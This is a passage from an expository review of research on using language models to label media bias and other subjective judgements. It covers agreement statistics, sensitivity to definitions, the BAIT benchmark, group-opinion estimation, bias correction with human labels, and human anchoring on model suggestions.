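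The researchers also tested the classifiers on altered sentences. When they inserted words such as "shockingly" into neutral sentences, the classifier trained on model-made labels switched to "biased" 66.4% of the time, compared with 41.3% for the other classifier. But it also changed its answer more often in response to irrelevant changes. When the researchers replaced one minority group with another, it kept its answer 85.2% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the other classifier.

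The experiment shows that models can use a small set of human labels to produce many more, but it doesn't show that they can work without human labels. BABE supplied the examples in the prompts, the ranking used to choose the models, and one of the two tests. If the students who labeled BABE overlooked a kind of loaded wording, it could therefore go unnoticed at every stage.

### The same articles under 24 definitions

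In the 2026 experiment on definitions of bias, Wessel and colleagues also gave the 300 articles to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model rated every article under all 24 definitions, for a total of 28,800 ratings. The models' average ratings ranged from 2.09 to 2.45 on the six-point scale, compared with 3.11 for people.

The table shows how far the average rating moved between the two concepts that differed most.

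| Who rated | Linguistic | Gender | Political | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 1.47 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Claude | 1.13 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| Llama | 1.25 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Qwen | 1.08 | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.71 |

Changing the definition of bias shifted the models' ratings about 1.3 to 4 times as much as people's, except for Llama on gender bias, which it hardly ever found under any definition. The models' stated confidence barely varied, so it couldn't be used to identify ratings that depended on the definition.

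Wessel and colleagues suggest that people bring a general idea of bias to the task, while models follow the wording more literally. That could be an advantage in a prescriptive corpus. But a label can change with the definition and still be wrong under it, and the experiment had no gold labels to check for this. The models also responded to changes that shouldn't matter much. For example, a longer explanation of the same concept, context bias, raised Qwen's ratings and lowered Llama's.

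GPT-4o and Claude agreed closely about which articles were more biased, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the category. Correlations between people and models were only 0.26 to 0.51. Wessel and colleagues warn that researchers who check one model against another could therefore find high agreement and miss that both differ from human judgement.

If Wessel and colleagues compared the models with average human ratings, noise in those ratings explains part of this gap, but probably not all of it. Each article had about seven ratings per category. With an alpha of 0.17, as for linguistic bias, the average of seven ratings has a reliability of about 0.59. Even a model that perfectly predicted what readers think on average would then correlate with these averages at only about 0.77, the square root of 0.59.

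### Newer models

These four models were not the strongest available in late 2026, and Wessel and colleagues did not test larger ones. The October 2026 benchmark *BAIT* covers more recent models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. For *BAIT*, two trained annotators marked nine kinds of cognitive-bias trigger in 50 news articles, and a third person decided the final labels.

The models came fairly close to people at identifying which triggers an article contained. With ten examples in the prompt, their F1 scores were 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.745 between the two annotators. But this task is easier than it looks, because one trigger, repeating a claim until it feels true, occurs in 45 of the 50 articles. Based on the published counts, a program that assigned the same four triggers to every article would score 0.59.

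Finding the passages was much harder. The best model scored 0.22, while the annotators scored 0.50 against each other. The real gap may be smaller, since the 0.50 appears to count shared words while the models had to recover whole triggers. Still, a corpus maker who wants a model to point out implied bias needs it to find these passages.

On average, the models in *BAIT* reported negativity bias in 39 articles, compared with 23 in the gold labels, and authority bias in 30, compared with 19. But the older models in the definition experiment gave lower ratings than people did, so corpus makers can't assume that models always err in the same direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right*, a study of models labelling civic debate, found errors in both directions. Mistral wrongly flagged 60.4% of harmless texts as hate speech, but all three models underestimated the share of texts opposing abortion by 24 to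 40 percentage points. The researchers tried four changes to the prompt, but none worked for every model.

### Allowing for human disagreement

When annotators disagree, no model can agree with all of them. In *Can LLMs Evaluate What They Cannot Annotate?*, Piot, Otero and colleagues (2025) therefore used a measure that accounts for this disagreement. They compared three small models with three human annotators per post on one Spanish and two English hate-speech datasets. The models received no definition of hate speech and could answer only "True" or "False".

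By ordinary kappa, two of the models hardly agreed with the human majority at all (0.05 at most), while the third, Mistral Nemo, reached 0.30 to 0.34. The adjusted measure, normalised cross-kappa, divides the agreement between the two groups by the agreement within them:

normalised cross-kappa = agreement between people and models / √(agreement among people × agreement among models)

It estimates how strongly the two groups' labels would correlate without random disagreement within each group. The estimates ranged from 0.36 to 0.41, which Piot and colleagues interpreted as partial similarity to human judgement.

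Most of this improvement comes from adjusting for disagreement among the models rather than among the people. On the Spanish dataset, the average kappa between a person and a model was about 0.12. Kappa among the people was 0.78, so adjusting for their disagreement alone raises the figure only to about 0.14 (0.12/√0.78). Kappa among the models was 0.20, and adjusting for that as well raises the figure to about 0.3, close to the published 0.36. But the models' disagreement wasn't random, because two of them, one built from the other, mostly gave the same answers, while Nemo answered differently.

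The models' errors on the HateXplain dataset show the same split. The majority vote of the three models missed 2,819 of about 5,900 hateful posts. Nemo missed only 620, but it flagged 7,175 posts that the human majority had not labeled hateful.

Piot and colleagues then asked whether such labels could at least rank classifiers in the right order. Nemo's labels did so almost perfectly, while those of another model nearly reversed the order on one dataset. However, the researchers had created these classifiers artificially by adding random errors to the human majority labels. A real classifier trained on a model's labels would share that model's mistakes, so the model's labels would rank it too high.

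### Estimating what a group thinks

The best case for models is in a different task, estimating the share of a group that would find a text objectionable. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 120 online comments, each labelled for toxicity by at least 50 people from the group in question. Models and other people estimated what percentage of, say, women would call a comment toxic. The models' estimates were more accurate than those of individual people, and for women, one model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

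This is useful but less impressive than it sounds, because a handful of labels is a poor estimate. If a share *p* of readers would call a text biased, the average of *k* readers' labels has an expected squared error of:

p × (1 − p) / k

For the report with the slight that 45% of annotators recognise, estimating that percentage from four human labels gives an expected squared error of 0.062. A model whose estimate is always 25 percentage points off has almost the same squared error (0.25² = 0.0625). Collecting a hundred human labels would reduce the typical error to about five points, but asking the model a hundred times would not reduce its error.

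Amin and colleagues also found that the models' errors grew as groups became more specific, and were generally larger for less common groups. Human guessers were better than most models at telling which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. Turning on a model's reasoning mode sometimes made its estimates worse. The model would apply its own rules for toxicity instead of estimating how people would answer, like an annotator who treats a descriptive task as a prescriptive one.

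### Combining model and human labels

Researchers can use a small number of human labels to correct a model's average. In its simplest form, the correction is:

corrected average = average model rating of all texts + average of (human rating − model rating) for the texts people rated

Suppose a model gives the texts in a collection an average offensiveness rating of 2.4. If people over 50 rate a random sample of those texts 0.6 points lower on average than the model does, the estimated average rating from that group for the whole collection is 1.8.

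In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) developed a way to spend the budget for human labels on the groups a language model represents worst. They first collect some human labels at random and use them to train a second program to predict the model's error based on annotators' age, gender, race and education. They then collect more labels from groups with a high predicted error, and weight the labels so that oversampled groups don't distort the result.

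The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are. The model was GPT-5.2, and the human budget was 200 labels.

| Method | Age 50 and over | Average of three age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, best of three prompts | 24.5 | 14.2 |
| Model plus human labels chosen at random | 5.6 | 3.9 |
| Model plus human labels aimed at weak spots | 5.2 | 6.0 |

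Almost all the improvement came from having any human labels. Targeting them helped the oldest group slightly but made the average over all groups worse. On a second task, rating politeness, targeting reduced the error for the oldest group from 13.6 to 11.2 points and again made the average slightly worse. Mehrotra and colleagues present the method as a way to help poorly represented groups, not to improve results overall. Prompting the model to answer as a member of a group could not replace asking people in that group.

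The correction applies to averages over many texts. It can show how offensive older readers find a forum, but it doesn't produce a better label for any particular comment, so it can't supply the labels needed to train a classifier.

### When people check a model's labels

A common compromise is to let a model suggest labels and have people approve or change them. *The Consensus Trap* describes a shift across the research literature from people producing labels to people checking a machine's labels. The danger is anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to the first answer they see.

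The best evidence comes from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 410 crowd workers. The workers tagged quotations from community discussions with themes such as mistrust of vaccines, a subjective task but not one about bias. Five workers read each quotation. Some saw no suggestions, while others saw GPT-4's suggested tags, either as text or already highlighted on the form.

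| | No suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between majority labels and GPT-4's | 40% | 81–87% |
| Overlap when all five workers had to agree | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's F1 score against the majority labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |

(The 0.79 is for suggestions shown as text.)

GPT-4's labels did not change, so its score rose only because the workers' labels moved closer to them. The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the discussions. The number of quotations for one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Workers who saw suggestions did not save any time, though they also had to rate the suggestions.

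Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the result, because workers who saw suggestions passed the comprehension questions about as often as those who didn't. They may have been right to accept some of the suggestions, which could have included themes they would have missed. That might even be a reason to show suggestions when the task is to find implicit bias. But Schroeder and colleagues had no independent standard for telling whether the suggestions improved the labels or workers just went along with them. Anyone who scores a model against labels it helped to produce has the same problem.

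Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *The Explanation Makes Sense*, found a similar influence on judgements of news. Their 124 participants classified articles as left, centre or right, then saw GPT-4's answer with a brief or detailed explanation and could change their minds. Their confidence rose whether or not GPT-4's answer matched the outlet's rating. The odds of switching were about three times as high with a detailed explanation as with a brief one. For example, if 10% switched after a brief explanation, 25% would switch after a detailed one. A persuasive explanation can evidently change a label, though some of the people who moved away from the outlet's rating may have been correct, because that rating is a poor guide to a single article.

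Corpus makers can limit anchoring by recording each annotator's own label before showing the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, and by keeping both labels. They should also have people label the test texts without seeing any model suggestions.

### Checking models against the labels they would replace

Pangakis and Wolken (2025), in *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, compared GPT-4's labels with human labels on a range of tasks. GPT-4's labels were generally good, but their quality varied widely, even between tasks on the same dataset. They rightly conclude that researchers must validate a model against human labels. Such validation would expose a model that flags every mention of a health agency as biased.

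But this check, like any score against gold labels, is circular if the labels are in doubt. *Investigating Bias in LLM-Based Bias Detection* (2024), a study of models' political bias, treats human labels as unbiased truth and acknowledges that this may affect its results. Comparing a model's labels with human labels can show where the model does worse than the annotators, but not where it does better.

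To compare a model with human annotators, people who know the subject could review the texts that the two labeled differently and a random sample of those that both called unbiased, as they would to compare two groups of annotators. The reviewers shouldn't know which labels came from the model.

Language models can help even if their labels aren't trusted to replace people's. In the definition experiment, each model rating came from a separate query, so the researchers could try every definition on every article without one rating influencing the next, as might happen with people. A corpus maker could do this before hiring annotators, find the texts whose ratings change most between definitions, and use them to write rules for difficult cases. They would still need to test the chosen definition on people, whose ratings don't shift in the same way.

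A model could also read far more context than a corpus maker can afford to pay annotators to read. It could search every outlet's coverage of the rent bill for mentions of a donation from the tenants' union, and a person could then check the reports it found. None of these experiments tested that, since they gave the models single sentences, posts or articles. The models therefore had no more chance than the annotators of discovering what a report had left out.
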